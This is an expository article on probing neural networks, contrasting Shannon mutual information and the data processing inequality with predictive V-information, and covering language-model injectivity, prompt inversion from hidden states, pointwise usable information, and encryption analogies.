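# Information constructed by computation: what a decoder can read from a neural network that a linear probe cannot

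## What is a probe, and why does information theory say that computation adds nothing?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the numbers an artificial neural network computes while processing it. The property might be whether a word is a noun, or whether a photograph contains a lion. Researchers use probes because they can't interpret the numbers by eye, and the network's final answer reveals little about the steps that led to it. Probes are easy to apply, but their results are hard to interpret. They often predict a property more accurately from a network's later stages than from its input, yet a basic theorem of information theory implies that no stage can hold more information about the property than the input did.

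### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network is a chain of fairly simple functions called layers. The input, whether text or an image, enters as a list of numbers. A typical layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the last layer's output matches the answers in the training data. The numbers a layer outputs are called activations, and the full list, or vector, of a layer's activations for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, has one such vector at every layer for each token (a word or a fragment of one).

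*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure for probing. A researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs it on inputs for which the property of interest is known, and records the representations at some layer. They then train a separate model, the probe, to predict the property from those representations alone. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network's representations encode the property.

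Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used about the simplest second model there is, a linear probe:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the representation, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b is a list of constants. Each label gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus that label's constant, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An MLP probe (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) inserts one or more hidden layers before the final step:

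p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

The extra layer matters because a linear probe can only add up a separate contribution from each activation. Suppose a property holds exactly when one of two activations is on and the other is off. No weighted sum of the two can pick out those cases, but an MLP probe with two hidden units can. The probe family, written V, is the set of functions from which training selects a probe, such as all linear classifiers.

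Training a probe means choosing its weights to make its cross-entropy small. Cross-entropy, measured in bits, is the average over the examples of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. An example contributes zero bits if p is 1, one bit if p is 1/2, and three bits if p is 1/8. Because a probe with many weights can memorise its training examples, researchers set some labelled examples aside and report the cross-entropy, or the share of wrong answers, on those.

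Alain and Bengio tried this on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They trained one linear probe on the raw image and one after each of the network's sixteen blocks of layers, each to predict the photograph's category. The probe's error on held-out photographs was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at nearly every step in between. Some of that fall may be an artefact of how many numbers each probe received. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, which gave probes 256 numbers on early blocks and 2,048 on late ones. But the error also fell where the count stayed constant, from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels and from 0.41 to 0.31 across the final three blocks.

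### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

The deeper layers of ResNet-50 cannot contain more information about the category than the earlier layers, in the sense of "information" that Claude Shannon defined in 1948.

Shannon's starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity when one knows only how frequent its values are:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Take eight words from a text, four nouns and four verbs, and let T be the part of speech of a word drawn from them at random. The entropy of T is one bit. Now suppose that two of the nouns come directly after "the" and that none of the other six words does. Someone who learns that the drawn word follows "the", which happens in two cases out of eight, has no uncertainty left. Someone who learns that it does not follow "the" still has two nouns and four verbs to choose between, with an entropy of 0.918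 bits. The average uncertainty that remains is 6/8 × 0.918, or 0.689 bits, so the clue removes 0.311 bits of the original one. That reduction is the mutual information between the clue X and the part of speech:

I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

Mutual information measures what a reasoner with the correct probabilities and unlimited computing power would gain from the clue, so it does not account for the effort of using it.

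The data processing inequality concerns what happens when someone transforms the clue before using it. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

The inequality holds because anyone who has X can compute f(X), so they learn no more about T from both than from X alone. They also learn at least as much from both as from f(X) alone. In the example, recoding "follows *the*" as 7 and "does not" as 3 keeps all 0.311 bits, and recoding both as 5 loses them all, but no recoding can add information. If f is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, another function can undo it. The inequality then applies in both directions, so X and f(X) carry the same amount of information about T, as the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show.

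Each layer of a network is such a function f, and so is any stack of layers. Alain and Bengio recognized this, and it led them to probes. They noted that whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and that the picture already contains that bit before a network processes it. They printed the picture beside the raw hexadecimal code of its file and observed that a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the picture. They concluded that networks produce computationally useful representations and that information content is the wrong concept for describing them.

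### The argument for using the best probe

Many researchers who studied language models still described probes as a way to find out how much information a representation holds. They also tended to prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task on its own instead of reading off what the network had computed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the talk of information literally and showed that it leads one to favor powerful probes, and then to a stranger conclusion.

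If the aim of probing is to learn how much a representation R tells us about a property T, then the quantity to estimate is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). Estimating H(T) is a matter of counting labels. The difficulty lies in H(T | R), which depends on the true probability of each label given each representation, and nobody knows those probabilities. A probe supplies a guess at them, q. The cross-entropy of the probe always comes out at or above the true conditional entropy, and the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities p and the guess, a quantity that is never negative:

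H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In the eight-word example, a crude probe that predicts "noun" after "the" and gives even odds everywhere else has a cross-entropy of 0.75 bits, so the mutual information is at least 0.25 bits. A better probe that has learned the true odds of one to two for the remaining words reaches the full 0.311 bits. No probe can exceed that, apart from sampling error in the test examples. Because the most accurate probe gives the highest lower bound, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex. In their view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property.

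Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, objected to that last claim by rearranging the same terms:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low cross-entropy can come from a representation that is rich in information, which makes the second term large, or from a probe that closely fits the true probabilities, which makes the third term small. The objection doesn't affect the rule of Pimentel and colleagues when there is only one representation, because the mutual information is then fixed and a lower loss can only mean a better probe. It matters when researchers compare two representations, as they usually want to do.

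The stranger conclusion needs the further assumption that no two sentences ever give a word exactly the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues considered this mild because there are only countably many sentences, while the vectors lie in a continuous space, so an exact match would be extremely unlikely. They set aside the finite precision with which computers store numbers. Under this assumption, the map from sentences to representations is one-to-one, so the data processing inequality holds with equality. The representations of a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its grammar, or about anything else, as the sentence itself. They proved this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to BERT. They accepted that we would therefore learn about language from a perfect probe, since it would measure how far sentences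 determine their grammatical labels, but nothing about the representations.

They still ran the experiment, using a multilingual version of BERT and eleven languages, including English and Telugu. For each estimate, they trained fifty MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. As a control, they gave the probes fastText vectors instead, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. They called the difference between the two estimates the gain, which is meant to measure what BERT's sensitivity to context contributes.

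The gain for part-of-speech tagging was small. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits unexplained and the fastText probe left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT beat the control in only five of the eleven languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu), and always by less than 9%. In the second task, dependency labelling, the probe predicts the grammatical relation between two words. Context should matter more for this task, because "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". BERT beat the control in every language, but the gain ranged from 1.2% of the entropy in Turkish to 12% in English.

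BERT's losses on part of speech in six languages cannot be true losses of information. A vector that is unique to a word in its sentence identifies that word, so it must be at least as informative as a fixed vector for the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative gains to the limits of learning from a finite training set, which is surely right. But this also means that the positive gains do not measure mutual information, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference. The experiment measured how much a well-tuned MLP could learn to extract from each kind of vector, given a certain amount of annotated text. Pimentel and colleagues came close to saying so when they called on the field to define "ease of extraction" properly. They knew of one possible attempt, the V-information of Xu and colleagues (2020), which counts only the information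 that a limited probe family can use.

### Does every sentence have its own representation?

In 2020 the one-to-one assumption rested on a plausibility argument. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that it holds for the type of network behind most current language models ("injective" means one-to-one). The theorem covers transformers that process text strictly from left to right, so that the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Engineers call these models "decoder-only", a term for the architecture that is unrelated to decoders in the sense of functions that read properties from representations. BERT uses context from both directions, so the proof does not cover it, and for BERT the assumption still rests on the plausibility argument.

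The conditions are fairly weak. The vocabulary and the maximum length of the text must be finite. Every component of the network must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out plain ReLU, though Nikolaou and colleagues checked that the activation functions of modern language models qualify. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, any two different prompts give different vectors at their last token with probability one.

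The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues exhibit one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights therefore separate them with probability one. This remains true after training because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights that has volume to one that has none. Exceptions can be built deliberately. If two tokens in the vocabulary have identical input vectors, prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide.

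Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six existing models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, compared the last-token vectors in about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. Samples cannot prove the claim for all prompts, but these suggest that rounding in real hardware does not break the theorem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to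 eight bits.

A one-to-one map has an inverse, and Nikolaou and colleagues gave an algorithm, SIPIT, that computes it. SIPIT starts with the vectors that a network produced at some layer, one for each position in the text, and recovers the tokens from left to right. At each position, it runs the network on the tokens found so far plus a candidate for the next one, and tries candidates until one reproduces the recorded vector. It uses gradients to guide which candidates to try, which keeps the number of trials low. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

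SIPIT provides a concrete way to build the perfect probe from the 2020 argument. The probe can find a word's part of speech from a hidden layer by running SIPIT to recover the text, then passing the text to any good grammatical tagger. This combined procedure is a legitimate function of the representations, and it extracts all the available information about part of speech. But the tagger does all the grammatical analysis. For this purpose, the representations are just an awkward way of storing the text, as an encrypted file would be.

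The difficulty of recovering a prompt depends on the method and on which vectors are available. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2 Small, which adjusts a continuous stand-in for each token and converts it to a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with a moderate amount of search and 97.5% with a large amount, at 27.5 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a set of 100 of the same length, at 0.65 seconds per token. The failures of the continuous search were mostly on common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose input vectors are close together, while names, digits and technical terms were recovered almost without error. All of these results use the vectors at every position. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou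 and colleagues left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

Recovery also requires exact or nearly exact vectors. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reconstructed 94% of GPT-2 text prefixes from clean vectors and 0% after adding noise, with the amount for each activation set according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. Noise that protects the text this well also makes the vectors less useful, and none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. This matters for the theory of probing because mutual information in a noiseless network gives full credit for any difference between two vectors, even one so small that a little noise would obscure it.

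### Every layer gets the same score

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers equals the entropy of the input for almost every choice of weights, so training doesn't change it. This holds for networks with no internal randomness, a finite set of inputs and strictly increasing activation functions. Earlier researchers had reported that the mutual information rose and then fell during training, but their curves came from rounding the activations into coarse bins before estimating it. To get a quantity that could change, Goldfeld and colleagues had to add noise to the hidden layers. The mutual information then tracked how tightly inputs of the same class cluster together.

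The same constancy holds for any property one might probe. In Zhu and Rudzicz's decomposition, the property's entropy and the mutual information are the same for any two layers of a one-to-one network. If a probe does better on layer 20 than on layer 3, the whole difference must therefore lie in the KL term, which Pimentel and colleagues regard as estimation error that a better probe would remove. The improvement with depth that probing studies have repeatedly reported would then reflect inadequate probes. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell, two members of the same group, called the 2020 result "rather unintuitive" and conceded that, with unlimited data and computation, nobody would have a reason to use a pretrained network.

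Training doesn't change the mutual information either, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues already applies to a transformer when its weights are first drawn at random. Random layers can help a linear probe. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's test error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers, and Belinkov cites several later studies in which probes decoded a good deal from randomised language models. But a linear probe's accuracy can still differ between the input and a random layer, or between a random layer and a trained one. The mutual information with any property is the same for the raw text, the first layer, the last layer and the last layer of an untrained copy, so it cannot measure anything that the network's computation achieved.

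## How is usable information defined, and how can computation create it?

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) kept the form of Shannon's definition but replaced its computationally unlimited reasoner with one that must choose its predictions from a fixed set of functions, V. They called the result predictive V-information. This quantity, also known as usable information, can rise from one layer to the next.

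### The definition

Let X be what the predictor observes and Y the property it tries to predict. In probing, X is a representation. The set V, which Xu and colleagues call a predictive family, is then the probe family. It contains functions that take a value of X and return a probability for each possible value of Y. Each function must also return probabilities when it gets an empty input, written ∅, which stands for seeing nothing. If f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to label y after seeing x, the V-entropy of Y given X is

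H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V

This is the lowest cross-entropy that functions in V can achieve, averaged over the true distribution of X and Y. The formula has an infimum ("inf") and not a minimum because a family may come arbitrarily close to a value without reaching it. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. V-information is the difference between the two:

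I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that probing experiments already come close to estimating usable information. Training a probe approximates the infimum, and the held-out examples approximate the true distribution. Researchers only need to report the probe's cross-entropy instead of its accuracy and subtract it from the cross-entropy of a predictor that receives no input.

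V must meet one condition, called optional ignorance. If some function in V can output a given probability distribution, V must also contain a function that ignores its input and always outputs that distribution, even when the input is ∅. The linear probe softmax(W h + b) meets this condition because, with W set to zero, b alone determines the output.

Without b, the probe does not satisfy optional ignorance. Suppose that 90% of the labels are "noun", the rest are "verb", and the representation is a single activation that always equals zero. A probe without b assigns 50% to each label on every example, so its average loss is one bit. A predictor that ignores the input and assigns 90% to "noun" has an average loss of only 0.469 bits. The V-information would be the second loss minus the first, or −0.53 bits. Xu and colleagues proved that under optional ignorance V-information is never negative,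 and that it is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

The definition uses the best function in V, which may not be the one somebody trained or deployed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates this with two systems that both have one bit of V-information relative to the same family, but one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

### Mutual information and R² as special cases

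If V contains every possible function, the best predictor outputs the true conditional probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information. For a smaller V, it helps to return to the KL term in Zhu and Rudzicz's decomposition, the amount by which a trained probe q exceeds the true conditional entropy. That excess has two parts:

KL = [H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X)] + [H_q(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X)]

The left bracket is the loss added by restricting the decoder to V. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls it the V-entropy gap. It remains even with infinite data and perfect training. The right bracket is the loss added by not finding the best function in V, and more data or better training can shrink it. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, only the right bracket is error. The left bracket can differ between two layers that carry the same Shannon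 information, which makes one layer more useful than the other to a decoder in V.

For properties that are numbers, such as the length of a sentence, V-information can equal the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance that a linear regression on X explains. This happens when each function in V predicts a bell curve whose centre is a linear function of X and whose width is fixed at the value Xu and colleagues chose. With that width, the negative log-probability of the true value is its squared distance from the centre, plus a constant. Without input, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the average squared distance is the variance of Y. With input, the best centre comes from linear regression, and the average squared distance is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The V-information is the difference between these two averages. If Y has a variance of 4 and the regression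 explains three quarters of it, the V-information is 3, in units of natural logarithms. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a benchmark of information measures for forecasting time series with the help of text, uses the R² of a ridge regression without multiplying it by the variance.

### A worked example: the exclusive-or of two bits

Let a and b be independent fair bits, let X be the pair (a, b), and let Y be the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two of the four equally likely pairs give Y = 1, so Y has an entropy of one bit. Since X determines Y, the mutual information between X and Y is also one bit.

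With two labels, a linear probe amounts to a logistic probe. It computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Whatever the weights are, the scores of the four pairs satisfy

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. This is a problem for the probe, which needs low scores for the pairs on the left, where Y is 0, and high scores for those on the right, where Y is 1.

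The cross-entropy loss on a pair is log₂(1 + e^s) if Y is 0 and log₂(1 + e^(−s)) if Y is 1. Both have the form log₂(1 + e^u), where u is s(0,0), s(1,1), −s(0,1) or −s(1,0). By the equation above, these four values of u average zero. The function log₂(1 + e^u) is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so the average loss over the four pairs is at least the function's value at zero, which is log₂ 2, or one bit. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of exactly one bit. The lowest average loss without the input is also one bit, so the usable information is 0 bits.

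The same argument applies beyond this example. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from representations, proves that if all classes have the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss. In the exclusive-or example, both classes average (½, ½). The paper also proves the converse for cross-entropy, that a linear probe can extract some information whenever the class averages differ.

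An added layer can pass on a and b and also output their product ab, which a single ReLU unit can compute because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab when a and b are bits. Since Y = a + b − 2ab, a linear probe on the three activations can use the score k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1), which is k when Y is 1 and −k when Y is 0. The log loss on every pair is then log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is 0.45 bits for k = 1, 0.01 bits for k = 5, and approaches zero as k grows, so the usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the map from (a, b) to (a, b, ab) is one-to-one.

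Researchers describe this result differently, but they disagree only about wording. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create V-information, which violates the data processing inequality. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with V-information, nothing violates the inequality, because a computed feature only makes existing information more usable. Shannon's inequality holds for mutual information but not for V-information.

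The example also shows that V-information depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Suppose a linear probe is given Y and must predict which of the four pairs occurred. Without Y, it needs two bits. With Y, it needs only one, because it can split its probability between (0,1) and (1,0) when Y = 1, and between the other two pairs when Y = 0. The usable information from Y to X is therefore 1 bit, although from X to Y it is 0. Xu and colleagues argued that such asymmetry is realistic, and pointed to one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

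### Accuracy and bits can disagree

The rule "answer 1 if a + b is greater than ½" is a linear threshold, and it gets three of the four original pairs right, failing only on (1,1). Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant answer, even though the usable information for linear probes is zero.

The two results are compatible because cross-entropy also depends on how confident a probe is. A logistic probe with the score 2(a + b − ½) implements the rule. It gives the correct label a probability of 73% on the three pairs it gets right, but only 5% on (1,1). Its average cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. Lowering the probe's confidence reduces the cross-entropy, which reaches its minimum when the probe gives even odds on every pair. A probe trained to minimise cross-entropy therefore does not learn the 75% rule. A researcher who searched for the most accurate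 threshold would report that the pair partly encodes Y linearly, while one who measured bits would report that it does not.

Ranking measures such as AUROC can also disagree with bits. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear score can be informative by this measure even when the class averages are equal. Suppose an activation is always 1 for nouns, while for verbs it is 0 two thirds of the time and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 1, so a logistic probe extracts nothing. But a random noun has a higher activation than a random verb in two thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance.

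### When a layer creates nothing for a decoder

The data processing inequality returns for any decoder family that can absorb the transformation. Let t be a transformation, such as a layer, and suppose that for every g in V the combined function "apply t, then g" is also in V. Any prediction that someone can make from t(X) with a function in V is then one that they could already make from X with another function in V. The infimum for X covers all these combined functions and possibly others, so

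H_V(Y | X) ≤ H_V(Y | t(X))

The no-input term is the same on both sides, and it follows that

I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I_V(X → Y)

If t changes the number of activations, V stands for the same kind of probe at each input size.

van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves a general version of this for statistical decision rules. The usual proof of the data processing inequality assumes that every decision rule is available, but all it needs is that the available rules remain available after one composes them with the transformation. Some restrictions satisfy this automatically. A fairness requirement, for example, applies to the whole path from the unknown facts to the action, and that path is the same however one divides it into steps. A limit on computation applies only to the steps after the observation, so moving a step from the decoder into the network can make a difference. van Rooyen leaves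 computational limits to future work.

For linear probes, the condition holds whenever t is linear. If t(x) = Ax + c, then

W(Ax + c) + b = (WA)x + (Wc + b)

which is again a weighted sum plus a constant. Multiplying activations by a weight matrix therefore creates nothing for a linear probe, and it can lose information if the matrix discards dimensions. All of the gain has to come from nonlinear steps such as ReLU. This requires that the probe's weights may take any value. If a researcher caps their size, or penalises large weights as is common in practice, a layer that merely multiplies every activation by ten can raise the usable information, because the probe can now reach higher scores with the same weights.

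A layer adds no usable information for a decoder that can carry out the layer's computation itself. In the exclusive-or example, an MLP probe with two hidden units can compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and Y is the first minus twice the second. The probe can extract the full bit from the original pair, so adding the product gives it no more information about Y.

| Decoder family | Usable bits from (a, b) | Usable bits from (a, b, ab) |
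|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0 | 1 |
| MLP probes with two hidden units | 1 | 1 |
| All functions | 1 | 1 |

MLP probes can still gain from other layers. Putting a ReLU layer in front of an MLP with one hidden layer gives an MLP with two hidden layers, which generally lies outside the original family. We can rule out a gain only if the family contains networks of every depth and width, or is equally broad. Whether a layer created usable information therefore always depends on the property being decoded and the decoder family.

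Limited knowledge can have the same effect as limited computation. Pimentel and Cotterell defined a measure for an agent that computes without limit but learns from finite data, and proved that the data processing inequality also fails for this measure. In their counterexample, the agent observes a random count and has to predict a label that depends on how far the count lies from its true mean, which the agent does not know. Subtracting the mean is one-to-one, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it helps the agent, which no longer needs to know the mean. The weights of a trained network can likewise contain facts that a probe would otherwise have to learn from its own examples.

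*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data where no particular property has been chosen. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset. The area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss gives a rough measure of it. One example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because it started from little more than the rules.

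### What a larger family can and cannot do

Adding functions to V never raises a V-entropy, because the infimum is then taken over more candidates. But it can lower V-information, which is the V-entropy without the input minus the V-entropy with it, if the first term falls more than the second.

Suppose again that 90% of labels are "noun" and that X reveals the label. V contains one function that reads X and assigns the correct label a probability of 99%. Optional ignorance then requires two constant functions, one that always gives "noun" a probability of 99% and one that always gives it 1%. The better constant costs 0.677 bits and the function that reads X costs 0.014 bits, so the V-information is 0.66 bits. If we add a constant function that always gives "noun" a probability of 90%, the lowest cost without X falls to 0.469 bits. The cost with X stays at 0.014 bits, so the V-information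 falls to 0.45 bits.

Ordinary probe families avoid this because they have a free bias term, the constants b. The best no-input predictor therefore matches the label frequencies exactly, and H_V(Y | ∅) equals the entropy H(Y) for every family in the comparison. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) use H(Y) directly in their definition in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. With that term fixed, enlarging V never reduces V-information, which can grow up to the mutual information. This holds at the population level, meaning for the true distribution and the best function in each family.

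If a richer family of probes contains every linear probe, but a probe trained from it has a worse cross-entropy than a linear one on the same representation, then training therefore failed to find the best function in the richer family, or there were too few examples to identify it. The result does not show that the property is "more linear than nonlinear". Two hidden units per label are enough for an MLP family to contain every linear probe, because an MLP can reproduce any score s as ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). An MLP with five hidden units and seventeen part-of-speech tags may not contain them all, and could do worse for that reason.

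In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) tested a related prediction on 58 trained image networks. They measured how well one layer's activations predict another's in 12,459 pairs of layers, using three families of maps: rotations and reflections, rotations and reflections with rescaling, and all linear maps with a constant. Each family contains the one before it, and in every pair the larger family gave the higher similarity. All three families are fairly easy to fit, so the result is weaker evidence about MLP probes, whose training can fail more easily.

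### Estimating V-information from a sample

Researchers have a finite set of labelled examples and not the true distribution. Xu and colleagues bounded the resulting error. Let Î_V be the V-information computed on N examples, using the functions in V that fit those same examples best. If every log-probability that the family can produce lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

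|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well the family can fit noise. To compute it, one gives each example a random plus or minus sign, finds the function in V whose log-probabilities follow the signs most closely, and averages the match over many draws.

The last term is large even without the complexity of the family. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and probes whose probabilities never fall below 0.7% (B = 5 in natural logarithms), it is 0.39 bits, more than twice the 0.16 bits that separated BERT from fastText on English parts of speech. Xu and colleagues also derived a bound for linear Gaussian predictors with weights of limited size. If the representation vectors have lengths up to 10 and Y lies between −1 and 1, their formula allows an error of up to 7.3 for the same 10,000 examples, although V-information cannot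 exceed 0.5 in this setting. Bringing the bound down to 0.5 takes about two million examples. These are worst-case guarantees and actual errors are usually much smaller, but the bounds are too large to confirm the differences that researchers report in a typical probing study.

The bound is more useful for explaining why estimates of usable information become less reliable as the family grows, even though a larger family can extract more of it. R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but at the same N it is higher for a larger family. If a probe has enough parameters to memorise all N examples, it can match any random signs, and Î_V may equal the full entropy of the labels even when the labels are random. Mutual information is the extreme case, where the family is so large that no such bound is available.

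A probe can score well on its training examples by memorising them, and on average it scores better there than the best function in V would on the true distribution. Testing on held-out examples removes the benefit of memorising, but estimates of usable information then tend to be too low, because no trained probe beats that best function on average. The underestimate tends to be larger for probes that are hard to train.

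In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) trained four language models for ten passes over SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass, the estimated usable information on the test set was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models assigned less probability to many correct answers than before but still chose them. Likewise, an overtrained MLP probe can appear to find fewer bits than a linear probe while its accuracy still looks good.

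### Usable information in a single example

V-information is an average, and two probes with the same average may succeed on different examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore defined a pointwise version, PVI. Let g be the best function in V without input and g′ the best function with input. For an example x with the label y,

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

If half of all words are nouns and the probe gives "noun" a probability of 100% for a particular noun, the PVI of that word is 1 bit. If the probe gives it 25%, the PVI is −1 bit, so the prediction for this word would have been better without the representation. The average PVI over all examples is the V-information, which cannot be negative even though individual values can. The average over a subgroup is not the V-information of that subgroup, because g and g′ are fitted to the whole distribution.

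Ethayarajh and colleagues found that very low PVI can reveal faulty data. Some of the lowest-PVI examples in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, had wrong labels. For instance, CoLA labels "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical, and the sentence's PVI for BERT was −3.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that models started to make wrong predictions at a PVI of around 0.5 bits in three datasets with different sets of labels.

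Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied PVI to more than six million product listings on Etsy to test whether sellers' texts had become more informative for AI systems that choose products. They used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for ChatGPT to make a selection decision about each listing, then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the decision with and without the listing's text. Usable information was 0.143 bits higher in listings created after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human participants found little or no change for people. Here V is the set of functions that further training of an eight-billion-parameter language model can produce, and as Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge, training is not guaranteed to find the best function in a family that large. The increase means that the text made GPT-5-mini's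 decisions easier for Llama to predict, not that GPT-5-mini selected more products.

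## What do the encrypted-input examples show, and where do they mislead?

Researchers who argue for usable information usually explain it with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything the original contains, but nobody can use it until someone decrypts it. The example shows well what mutual information leaves out, but it is a less reliable guide to how much usable information encrypted data contains, because that amount depends on which decoders we allow.

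### Encrypted messages, two primes and three boxes

Xu and colleagues begin with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The formal version of the example uses RSA, a cipher with a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. With tiny numbers, the public key might be (33, 3) and the private key 7. To encrypt the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The receiver computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4 back. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. But real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, and no publicly known method factors their products in a feasible time.

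For anyone who has the public key, the plain text and the encrypted text determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with any label Y. Xu and colleagues let t be the decryption function and V "a class of natural language processing functions", and conclude that

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Hewitt and colleagues brought the example of an encrypted document into the debate about probing. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the decrypted version is more useful because the reader doesn't have to decrypt it. They argue that BERT processes a sentence in a similarly useful way. They contrast BERT with a function that gives every sentence its own integer. This function does nothing helpful, but because it is one-to-one, the integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation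 does. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that a perfect probe reveals nothing about representations, but Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

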